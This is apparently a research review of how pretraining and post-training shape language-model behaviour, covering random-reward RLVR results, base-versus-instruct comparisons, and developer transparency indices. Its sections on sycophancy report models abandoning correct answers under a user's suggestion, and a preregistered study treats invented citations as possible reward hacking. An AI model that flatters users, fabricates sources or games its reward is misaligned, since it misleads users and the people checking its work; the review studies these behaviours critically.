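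OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% and gained 15.5 points from correct rewards, but its score stayed roughly flat with random, incorrect and format rewards. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at 36.8%. Its largest gain, about 7 points, came from informative rewards, and it generally did not benefit from the others.

Random rewards also serve as a control. In Qwen, correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points and random rewards a gain of 21.4, so telling the model which answers are right added 7.7 points. In OLMo, nearly all of the 15.5-point gain depended on that information. RLVR therefore produced about twice as large a gain in Qwen as in OLMo, but the information in the reward contributed only about half as many points.

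### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues' main explanation is a habit that Qwen2.5-Math acquired in pretraining. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code to work through the problem and predicted the output itself, since it couldn't run the code. These responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

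This is only a correlation, so the researchers also induced the habit directly, without any training, by making each model begin its response with "Let's solve this using Python".

| Model | Change (points) | Python prompt | Usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
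| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |

Code clearly helps the Qwen-Math models. But the effect has opposite signs in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the result does not hold even across the Qwen family.

But code can't be the whole explanation. When only responses without Python could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500.

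### Remembering the answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen's training data included the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, neither model completed any problem exactly.

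This is strong evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show that contamination caused the gains from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. The model improved steadily with correct rewards but not reliably with random ones.

Strong mathematical ability could still explain the results, although the paper concludes otherwise, because the new problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and a habit that helps with competition problems may not help there. Shao and colleagues compare results on more similar problems. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, which postdates the model's training data, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between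 −0.4 and 4.5 points. This difference also points to contamination, although each AIME set has only 30 problems.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen2.5's layers after training with spurious rewards. It found that activity in layers 18 to 20 triggered the retrieval of memorised solutions, which later layers adapted into an answer. This supports memorisation as one mechanism behind Qwen's gains, but memorisation can't explain gains on problems the model has never seen.

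Some of the gain may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat template than without it, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it had without the template. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team reported that adding meaningless placeholder text to the prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed the gain from putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

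### How can random rewards have a consistent effect?

Random rewards should push a model in random directions that cancel out, but Shao and colleagues attribute the consistent effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do.

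Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the model often improved with clipping turned off, whereas Shao and colleagues had found that performance without clipping rose or fell by chance. Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. But with random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, so the much smaller correction could still matter if it always went in the same direction.

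They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less harm. If n of a model's G responses to a problem are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 responses, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when either 14 or 2 are correct, so it doesn't by itself favour strong models over weak ones. Chen and colleagues add an argument about which errors dominate, which applies to models that are right more than half the time. Their experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 gained from random rewards, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. However, they note that the distilled model's base and teacher were also contaminated on MATH-500.

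Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the starting model more directly in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Averaged over 16 runs each, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on newly generated arithmetic word problems and the later one gained 4.5. With a different set of stored responses, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Since both checkpoints learned from identical responses, the number of correct responses can't explain why the later one gained more.

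In ordinary training with random rewards, where the model generates its own responses, the early mid-training checkpoint gained 26.8 points on average. Four of its eight runs produced most of that gain. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Whether OLMo 2 appears to benefit from random rewards therefore depends on the checkpoint. Exact memorisation is an unlikely cause because the problems were new. But OLMo's mid-training data was selected partly for such tasks, so training on the test task may have prepared the model to improve with random rewards.

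*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the debate open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations can also all be partly right. Random rewards may amplify whatever a model already does often, which could be writing code in one model and recalling answers in another.

A new RLVR method tested only on Qwen2.5-Math needs at least a random-reward control and a test on another family. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods, one that trains on a single problem and one that rewards the majority answer. Both worked on Qwen but often failed on other model families. Wang and Heckel's procedure for equalising task familiarity combines similar steps, so it may not equalise familiarity in other families as well as it did in the Qwen models. In February 2026, Shao and colleagues revised their paper to add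 that gains from random rewards on Qwen need not reflect real improvements in capability.

### The same recipe on more mature base models

An effect can also depend on how far pretraining has progressed. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) studied how well models write step-by-step instructions, such as how to sell a share of an apartment. A small judge model checks each set of instructions for any error that would prevent success, and the score is the percentage of sets with no such error. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 80.5% of cases.

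Chang and colleagues applied one post-training recipe, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, to successive pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. SFT added between 3.39 and 5.36 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.56 points at the checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.33 points at the end. They infer that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies abilities from pretraining rather than teaching the answer format, which a model could presumably learn from an early checkpoint too.

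The same reinforcement learning recipe improved one checkpoint by almost 17 points more than the other. Subtracting each base model's score doesn't remove this difference. If the two checkpoints had been base models from different companies, an observer might have concluded that one company was far better at reinforcement learning. Newer base models have usually trained on more data, so newer post-training methods can look better only because developers apply them to more mature models.

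Adjusting for the base model's score may not help either. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo 2 checkpoints that each solved 3.5% of the same arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

Whether an effect varies can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose reinforcement learning always triples the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model at 2% would rise to about 6%, and a model at 20% to about 43%. The gains are 4 and 23 points, much like the real ones, even though the odds tripled in both cases. Someone deciding whether reinforcement learning is worth its cost should look at the gain in points. But a difference in points alone doesn't show that the training works differently in the two models.

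Some effects vary much less. Chang and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to three finished models, which improved by 13.2 points for Qwen3 4B, 10.1 for Qwen3 8B and 10.6 for Olmo 3 7B Think. This is reasonable evidence that the method works on more than one current model family, at least on the task it directly rewards.

### From small models to large ones

An effect can hold across model sizes by staying the same or by changing predictably. The best learning rate, for example, usually falls as models grow. König and colleagues note that predictions across scale work well for pretraining loss but have a mixed record for benchmark scores.

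Even within one family, whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size can depend on the treatment. The Python prompt helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B more than the 7B version, while random rewards helped the 1.5B version less.

Chang and colleagues continued training Olmo 3 7B and 32B on data that included the source documents for some test questions up to ten times. This raised the score on those questions by at most 3.3 points for the 7B model (from 14.0% to 17.3%) and 6.1 points for the 32B model (from 33.3% to 39.4%). The gain in points was nearly twice as large for the 32B model, but the odds rose by about 30% for both, so a researcher who extrapolated the change in odds from the 7B model would have predicted the 32B result well.

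Results from only two model sizes can't show whether a trend will continue at larger sizes. An effect of 2 points at 1 billion parameters and 4 points at 10 billion might grow to 6 at 100 billion, or it might stay at 4. Testing a third size would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How many families are enough?

A single counterexample, OLMo 2, was enough to show that random rewards don't improve every model, but supporting a general claim takes much more evidence.

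Suppose a treatment raises scores by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points in five independent families. The mean, m, is 6 and the standard deviation, s, is about 3.2. Two different ranges follow, where k is the number of families and t is a multiplier that depends on k (2.78 for five families):

Average effect: m ± t × s / √k

Effect in a new family: m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 95% confidence interval for the average effect is about 2 to 10 points, so the average is clearly positive. But the predicted range for the effect in the next family is about −4 to 16. With 20 families and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval narrows to 4.5–7.5 points, while the predicted range for a new family still reaches slightly below zero. Adding families improves the estimate of how much the effect varies but doesn't reduce that variation.

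An effect that appears in every model family tested may still be absent from many others. If ten randomly chosen families all show a positive effect, up to about a quarter of all families could still lack it, at the 95% confidence level. With three families, that figure is 63%.

These calculations assume that the families are independent and representative. Shao and colleagues tested ten models, but from only three families. The variety of families matters as much as their number, so researchers should choose families that differ in whatever might modify the effect. For RLVR on mathematics, a good sample would include models with and without specialised mathematical pretraining, at different stages of maturity, and with different amounts of exposure to the benchmark. Five families chosen this way could be more informative than 15 trained on similar synthetic data.

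### When both pretraining and post-training matter

Some studies trace a behaviour to pretraining and others to post-training. The cross-tuning experiment found that the base model mattered more than the instruction data for most cognitive biases, while the fact-checking study found that doubt about people with lower-status jobs depended on the post-training recipe. These results concern different behaviours, so both can be right.

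Two studies could disagree about what causes the same behaviour and both be right, because each can detect only the effects of things that vary in its sample. Suppose two base models have sycophancy rates of 5% and 15%, and every available post-training recipe adds 30 points. The instruct models will have rates of 35% and 45%. The whole difference between them comes from pretraining, although post-training produced most of the sycophancy in both. A study that compared one base model before and after post-training would find a 30-point effect of post-training.

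Sometimes an effect can't be meaningfully divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning because it required both. Reinforcement learning with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, from 49.4%, but the gain depended on what the model had learned in pretraining.

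## Has post-training been shown to cause sycophancy, political bias or fabrication?

Some of the behaviours that most concern alignment researchers seem to appear only after post-training. If post-training causes them, developers can look for a remedy there rather than in trillions of tokens of pretraining data. Researchers have claimed that post-training causes sycophancy, political bias and invented citations, mostly based on comparisons between base models and their instruct versions.

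### Do base models give in to users?

Researchers have disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic. In 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions, even without reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran a similar test on OpenAI's base models and reported no sycophancy at any size. The two tests covered different companies' models, so both reports could be right.

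In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five pairs of base and instruct models, each model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue. In the cue closest to sycophancy, the user says they believe a particular wrong answer is correct. The other six cues include irrelevant facts, solved examples with wrong answers, and a fake earlier turn in which the assistant picked the wrong option.

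The models had to answer with a single letter. A question counted as *flipped* if the model got it right without the cue but chose the cue's answer when the cue was present, and as *resisted* if the model was right both times. The percentages in the table are the number of flipped cases divided by the total number of flipped and resisted cases.

| Model | Base: flipped / resisted | Base | Instruct: flipped / resisted | Instruct |
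|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 / 3,162 | 0.3% | 5,953 / 6,733 | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 / 3,925 | 1.6% | 5,222 / 11,236 | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 / 1,342 | 6.6% | 5,626 / 5,664 | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 / 3,427 | 7.6% | 7,146 / 3,900 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 / 4,668 | 54% | 3,677 / 11,906 | 24% |

Gupta and colleagues compare raw counts of flips and report that four of the five base models flipped less than 5% as often as their instruct versions. This exaggerates the gap, because the base models initially got fewer questions right and so had fewer chances to flip. The gap is still very large when flips are counted as a percentage of the questions each model initially got right.

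A bigger problem is that a model can look resistant without really answering the questions. If it replies "A" to everything, it is right whenever the answer is A, with or without the cue, so those cases count as resisted and none count as flipped. For one of the cues, the base versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all have 0 flipped cases and 81 resisted ones. Four different models are unlikely to get identical results by working through the questions, so they were probably giving a fixed letter.

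Qwen2.5 is the exception, because post-training made it less susceptible. Gupta and colleagues treat it as an outlier and suggest that the use of earlier instruct models to prepare its pretraining data might be the reason, though they could not test this. But Qwen's base model is also the one that answered the most questions correctly without a cue and kept to one of the two expected answers with a cue, so the test may have worked best on it.

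OLMo 2's staged release shows that its response to cues changed during SFT. Among questions the model got right without a cue, adding one changed its answer on 5.3% as a base model and 57.7% after SFT. SFT may have taught it to follow cues. It may also have taught it to answer multiple-choice questions in this format, which would let cues affect its answers for the first time.

### How much was there before post-training?

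Gupta and colleagues also looked for the tendency in the models' internal activity. For each cue, they averaged a model's activity over flipped cases and over resisted cases, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. They then tested how well this direction separated flipped from resisted cases on a new dataset. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random flipped case scores higher than a random resisted one. The instruct models averaged between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance level.

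Most base models flipped too rarely for this method, so the researchers ran each one on prompts labeled by whether its instruct version had flipped or resisted. They then tested whether they could distinguish the two groups using the base model's activity. Because some questions are harder than others, they repeated the test without the cues and subtracted the result. Outside Qwen, this left a signal of only 0.01 to 0.09. The instruct models scored 0.20 to 0.31 above chance, and the researchers conclude that post-training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold.

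That ratio is probably too high, because they subtracted the no-cue control from the base models' scores but only chance from the instruct models' scores. The average also hides a large difference between cues:

| Cue | Instruct | Base | Base, cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Average of five other cues | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

For the cue that most resembles sycophancy, a good part of the signal was therefore present before post-training.

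In the instruct models, subtracting the direction from the internal activity restored the right answer in 7–20% of flipped cases, compared with under 5% for a random direction. This is good evidence that the direction influences a finished model's answers, but it doesn't show which part of training produced the direction.

### Is it only obedience?

Gupta and colleagues argue against the explanation that post-training simply makes models more responsive to instructions, with a user's suggestion being one kind of instruction. They point out that the instruct models also gave in to the other cues, which are not instructions. For each cue, they also tried to predict flips using a direction built from all the other cues. This did worse than the cue's own direction in every case they checked on Llama and Qwen, which is evidence against a single "follow the context" mechanism.

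They accept that post-training could still change how models use context more broadly. In ordinary use, people want an assistant to copy the pattern in their examples and stay consistent with what it said earlier. A model that learned to do both would be easy to mislead with wrong examples or a fake earlier turn, even if it had learned nothing about pleasing users.

The study shows at most that post-training in most of these families produced models whose one-letter answers a misleading cue can easily change. We don't know how well the base models would resist the cue if they were properly answering the questions. The result may not carry over to models that reason before answering. In a pilot with written-out reasoning, the researchers found a much weaker direction, largely unrelated to the original one.

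### Taking a country's side

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that geopolitical bias, too, originates in post-training. They tested seven base/instruct pairs with 7 to 9 billion parameters, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. Each prompt described an incident between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably or less justifiably.

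They measured each model's preference in log-odds, averaged over both orders of the countries. A score of 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the English results for the Chinese-made models:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
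| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04, so six of the seven shifts were in the direction one might expect from the developer's location. Seven coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven one time in eight (p = 0.125). A test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032.

The Mistral result is hard to interpret. Its base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers, and its instruct version put 9% on them in English. Mistral's developer is French, but the instruct model was unfavourable to France in English (−1.46) and favourable only in French (+0.45). Yi's result depended on the scoring. The model often opens its answer with a bracket, and it seemed to have moved towards China until the researchers allowed for this.

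Qwen is the most convincing case, since the base and instruct versions both put at least 99% of their probability on the permitted answers. The instruct prompts included a sentence acknowledging both sides, but making the base and instruct prompts match on this point barely changed the gap. But when Bladon and Bent let the instruct model write an explanation before choosing, it picked China almost exactly as often as the other country. Its average log-odds at the moment of choosing were +0.84, far below +2.91.

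It is also unclear whether the base models were neutral, because a model that always answers "A" scores zero once the researchers average over both orders of the answer options. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) similarly warns that scores near the centre of a political test may reflect a weak signal rather than a centrist position.

Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training might either create a preference or make an existing one visible to their test. They also can't tell which stage was responsible, or whether any developer intended the result. Their title is stronger than this evidence supports, especially since post-training itself uses data.

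By contrast, an older comparison found less bias after instruction tuning. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) studied models' answers about disputed territories, which tended to favour the claimant whose language the question was in. The bias score was 94.2 for BLOOM, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters, and 37.1 for its instruction-tuned version. This is a different outcome from the one discussed above, but it shows that post-training doesn't increase every kind of geopolitical bias.

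### Political leanings in pretraining

Research suggests that pretraining plays a larger role in left–right political bias. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to classify large samples of training documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by about 1.8 to 1 in Olmo 3's pretraining data and 6.3 to 1 in its SFT data. Across eight policies, such as a larger welfare state, the correlation between the positions in the data and the models' answers averaged 0.88. Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions.

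Each of those correlations rests on only eight policies. The pretraining datasets are so similar politically (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model's answers would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. The data vary too little for a comparison of these models to show what a different political mix would do. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations as associative, not causal.

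Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured models' perplexity on speeches from eight political groups in the European Parliament. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts a text. The perplexities of base and instruct versions correlated at 0.97 or higher, and both versions predicted speeches from the large centre-left and centre-right groups best. Lerner and Yvon infer that instruction tuning hardly affects political fairness. That may be true of text prediction, but a model can predict a party's speeches well without taking its side when a user asks for an opinion.

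Post-training seems to change how openly models take sides. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B the opening "Medicare for All would". The base model continued with "be a disaster for the American people", while the instruct model described the policy neutrally. Tam also scored both models on 84 prompts along an internal direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets, and the base model's scores varied more than three times as much as the instruct model's.

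Tam concludes that post-training hides partisan structure without removing it. However, Tam identified the partisan direction in the instruct model and warns that it may not measure partisanship in the base model. There is stronger evidence that post-training changes behaviour. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) found that neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% in Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5% to 16% in Qwen2.5 14B.

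These findings are compatible with Bladon and Bent's, because a model can get its political associations from pretraining and learn in post-training which of them to express. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on politically biased data shifted a model's politics. But that doesn't show how much ordinary post-training shifts them, or whether it usually does so in one direction.

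### A preregistered study of invented citations

Researchers who compare public models can choose among many models, prompts and scoring methods, so they can easily report whichever combination looks most striking. *Preregistration* guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can tell predictions from later discoveries. Preregistration doesn't address confounding, and since public models already exist, researchers may know something about their behaviour when writing the plan.

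In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered a plan in May to study why models invent sources. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to capture. If training rewards answers that look well supported, a fake citation may earn as much reward as a real one.

Naboulsi tested 12 checkpoints, four from each of three staged releases: Tülu 3 8B, Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 2 13B. The 900 test questions covered US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. Naboulsi asked each question in four ways: with nothing added, with a request for at least two citations, with a statement that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources.

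The main tests could not use closed models because their developers don't release base versions, so there was no version without post-training to compare them with.

| Registered prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Fabrication rises with post-training, most steeply for obscure works | It rose, but not more steeply for obscure works |
| Asking for citations raises fabrication more in post-trained models | Supported |
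| A classifier can detect fabrication from the internal activity of Tülu 3 70B | Not tested on that model |
| A simple judge of surface features prefers post-trained answers | Supported |

On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the increase appeared by the end of SFT, which has no reward signal. This is evidence against reward being the main cause, although SFT data can include text from models that were trained with rewards.

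The clearest result concerns the request for citations:

| Answers with a fabricated citation | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

The request raised fabrication by 39.5 points in post-trained models and lowered it by 8.3 points in base models, a difference of 47.8 points. Answer length doesn't explain this, because post-trained models fabricated citations 28 points less often when the prompt asked only for a long answer.

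The base models may have low fabrication rates mainly because they seldom cite anything. The study counts an answer with no citations as free of fabrication. OLMo 2 13B's base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so its overall fabrication rate could not exceed 5.3%, however unreliable its citations were. The final version cited something in 76.3% of its answers. Naboulsi also accepts that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results. A model that has learned to do as asked, but can't look anything up, will invent sources when a user demands them.

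The judge experiment shows how training might reward fabricated citations. A simple classifier that did not check whether citations were real picked the final model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. This fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so the classifier was mostly rewarding the number of citations. This makes reward hacking plausible, but Naboulsi did not change the reward in any model's training.

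### How the study departed from its plan

Naboulsi lists 14 amendments, the most serious of which is about sample size. The plan named 23 checkpoints, but the study collected 12, and Naboulsi noticed the shortfall only after the main analysis. The smaller sample cut the chance of detecting the predicted extra rise for obscure works from 97.5% to 73%, so finding no such rise was weaker evidence against the prediction than it seemed.

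Naboulsi then added three of the missing checkpoints, following a rule fixed before any of them was tested. This raised the chance of detecting the predicted pattern to 83%, but the pattern again did not appear. The effect of asking for citations remained, with a difference of 41.5 points. But one of the added models, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B, went from 47.8% to 71.7% when asked for citations, much like a post-trained model. Base models therefore don't always fabricate less when asked for sources.

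Another amendment corrected the scoring. A hand check found that 8 of 20 citations that an automated search had marked as real were fabricated. Before the main analysis, Naboulsi had a language model recheck 6,852 such citations. The correction raised the main difference from 33.5 to 47.8 points, and the paper reports both figures. In a hand-labelled sample, the language model caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Naboulsi did all the labelling alone, so the exact rates are less certain than the large difference between base and post-trained models.

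The plan also had no rule for what to conclude if asking for long answers caused more fabrication than asking for citations, which a pilot suggested might happen. Under Naboulsi's first draft of a rule, no outcome would have counted against the hypothesis. Reviewers caught this, and the final rule counted more fabrication from long answers as evidence against the hypothesis. Asking for citations turned out to cause more fabrication than asking for long answers. Because the study was preregistered, readers can compare the original plan with each change and its date.

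### Which claim has the strongest evidence?

The claim about fabricated citations has the best causal support. The study tested three models on the same questions at successive training stages, and the increase is large under both scoring methods. The results support the conclusion that these recipes made models produce many more fabricated citations, largely by making them cite more, but they don't show that rewards caused this. The three main sequences also use closely related recipes from one institute, so the very small p-value (about 10⁻³⁴) is little evidence of what another developer's recipe would do.

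The evidence on sycophancy ranks second of the three. It covers five developers' recipes, and sycophancy changed sharply in OLMo 2 during SFT. But several base models may not have been answering the questions, and the effect was reversed in Qwen2.5. A fairer test would give base models plain prompts with a few solved examples, and count only questions on which they clearly do better than always choosing the same letter.

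The claim that post-training causes political bias is the weakest of the three. Qwen2.5's shift towards China is large in the forced-choice test but shrinks when the model explains its answer, and the pattern across developers could be chance. The case for pretraining is no stronger, because it rests mainly on correlations between models and datasets with very similar politics. Researchers would need a design like cross-tuning that varies the political content of both pretraining and post-training to separate their effects.

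## How much do developers disclose about their training recipes?

Tracing a behaviour to a part of training always requires some knowledge of what the developer did. Naboulsi could find the stage at which invented citations appeared only because the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. Most developers publish far less, and some now publish less than they used to.

### Thirteen companies, 100 questions

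The broadest survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. It rated one flagship model from each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover how the company built the model, including its data, compute and training stages, and the rest cover the model's properties, release and use.

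The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed on 89.4% of them. Companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised the scores by almost 10 points on average.

The final average was 40.7 out of 100. The table gives the total scores of eight companies and the percentage of indicators each satisfied in three areas.

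| Company and model | Total | Where the data came from | Properties of the data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 66 | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% |
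| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% |

The average company scored 9.2 on the 34 indicators about building the model. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final training run used. About half described their training stages and what each stage trained the model to do. Seven named the models that theirs depended on, such as a teacher used for distillation. For the other six, an outsider can't rule out interference from another company's model. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.

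DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make many of the open-weight models that researchers compare, average only 30 points. Anyone can download Qwen 3 and measure how it behaves, but finding out what might have caused that behavior is much harder.

A company can satisfy an indicator and still disclose less than a causal study needs. For most kinds of data, it only has to name its five largest sources. It can also earn some points by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it.

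### Did companies become more secretive?

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but several things changed at once, so the drop may not reflect a decline in transparency alone. Comparisons of model families have the same problem.

Part of the fall in the average score came from a change in which companies were scored. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only 5 or 6 points, going by the changes reported for each. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which lowered the overall average by another 8.5 points. The remaining 3 points or so came from the absence of companies that had scored above average in 2024.

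The indicators also changed, with only nine of the 100 staying the same. Another 55 were new, and the researchers had modified, split or merged the others. Some became stricter. In 2024, a company earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised in post-training.

Companies also cooperated less. According to the project website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25, probably in part because companies can add unpublished facts to their own reports and in part because secretive companies are less likely to write one. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's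 score fell by 37 points, the largest drop, though its flagship had also changed from an open-weight model to a closed one.

Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4, and it lost the points it had earned for describing training stages and objectives. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate decline, so the examples don't show how common it is. Two companies became much more open, with Writer's score rising from 56 to 72 and IBM's from 64 to 95.

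The team released this edition on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). This edition was still the latest on the project's website in July 2026.

### The same questions for successive releases

Islam and Zaman avoided the problem of changing indicators in their October 2026 audit of pretraining disclosure by scoring all 41 releases, from 17 families, on the same 24 indicators from the 2025 index. Fully open releases satisfied 16.07 indicators on average, and open-weight releases satisfied 5.19. The lowest score among fully open releases was 14, and the highest among open-weight releases was 10. Part of this gap is due to the definitions, because publishing data and code makes a release fully open and also earns it points.

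In ten of the families, they could compare successive releases:

| Family | Scores out of 24, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 |
| Gemma | 5, 5, 4 |
| Llama | 10, 6, 8 |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 |
| Phi | 5, 9, 7, 3 |
| Qwen | 5, 3, 3, 5 |
| OLMo | 15, 17, 17 |
| K2 | 17, 15 |
| Marin | 16, 16 |

The disclosure score fell in 11 of the 24 steps from one release to the next, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. This is weak evidence that disclosure is declining. DeepSeek accounts for three of the falls. Islam and Zaman scored the documentation available in 2026, so developers had had more time to add to it for older releases. They also counted information from an earlier release only if the developer had said it still applied, so a developer that kept the same procedure without mentioning it would lose points.

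The totals can also hide changes in what developers disclose. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but only 14 of those points were for the same items. Olmo 3 gained points for its web crawling, the mix of subject domains in its data and its computing hardware. It lost the points OLMo 2 had earned for the compute used in the final training run, the compute provider and the models it depended on. A researcher comparing the two generations therefore couldn't adjust for both compute and subject mix using their documentation alone, because it lacks a satisfactory compute figure for Olmo 3 and a satisfactory subject mix figure for OLMo 2.

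Llama's score rose between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, mainly because Meta said more about how it had processed the data. But Meta no longer gave enough information about the mix of languages. Llama 1's report listed the data sources and how heavily each was sampled, but neither later report has an equivalent breakdown.

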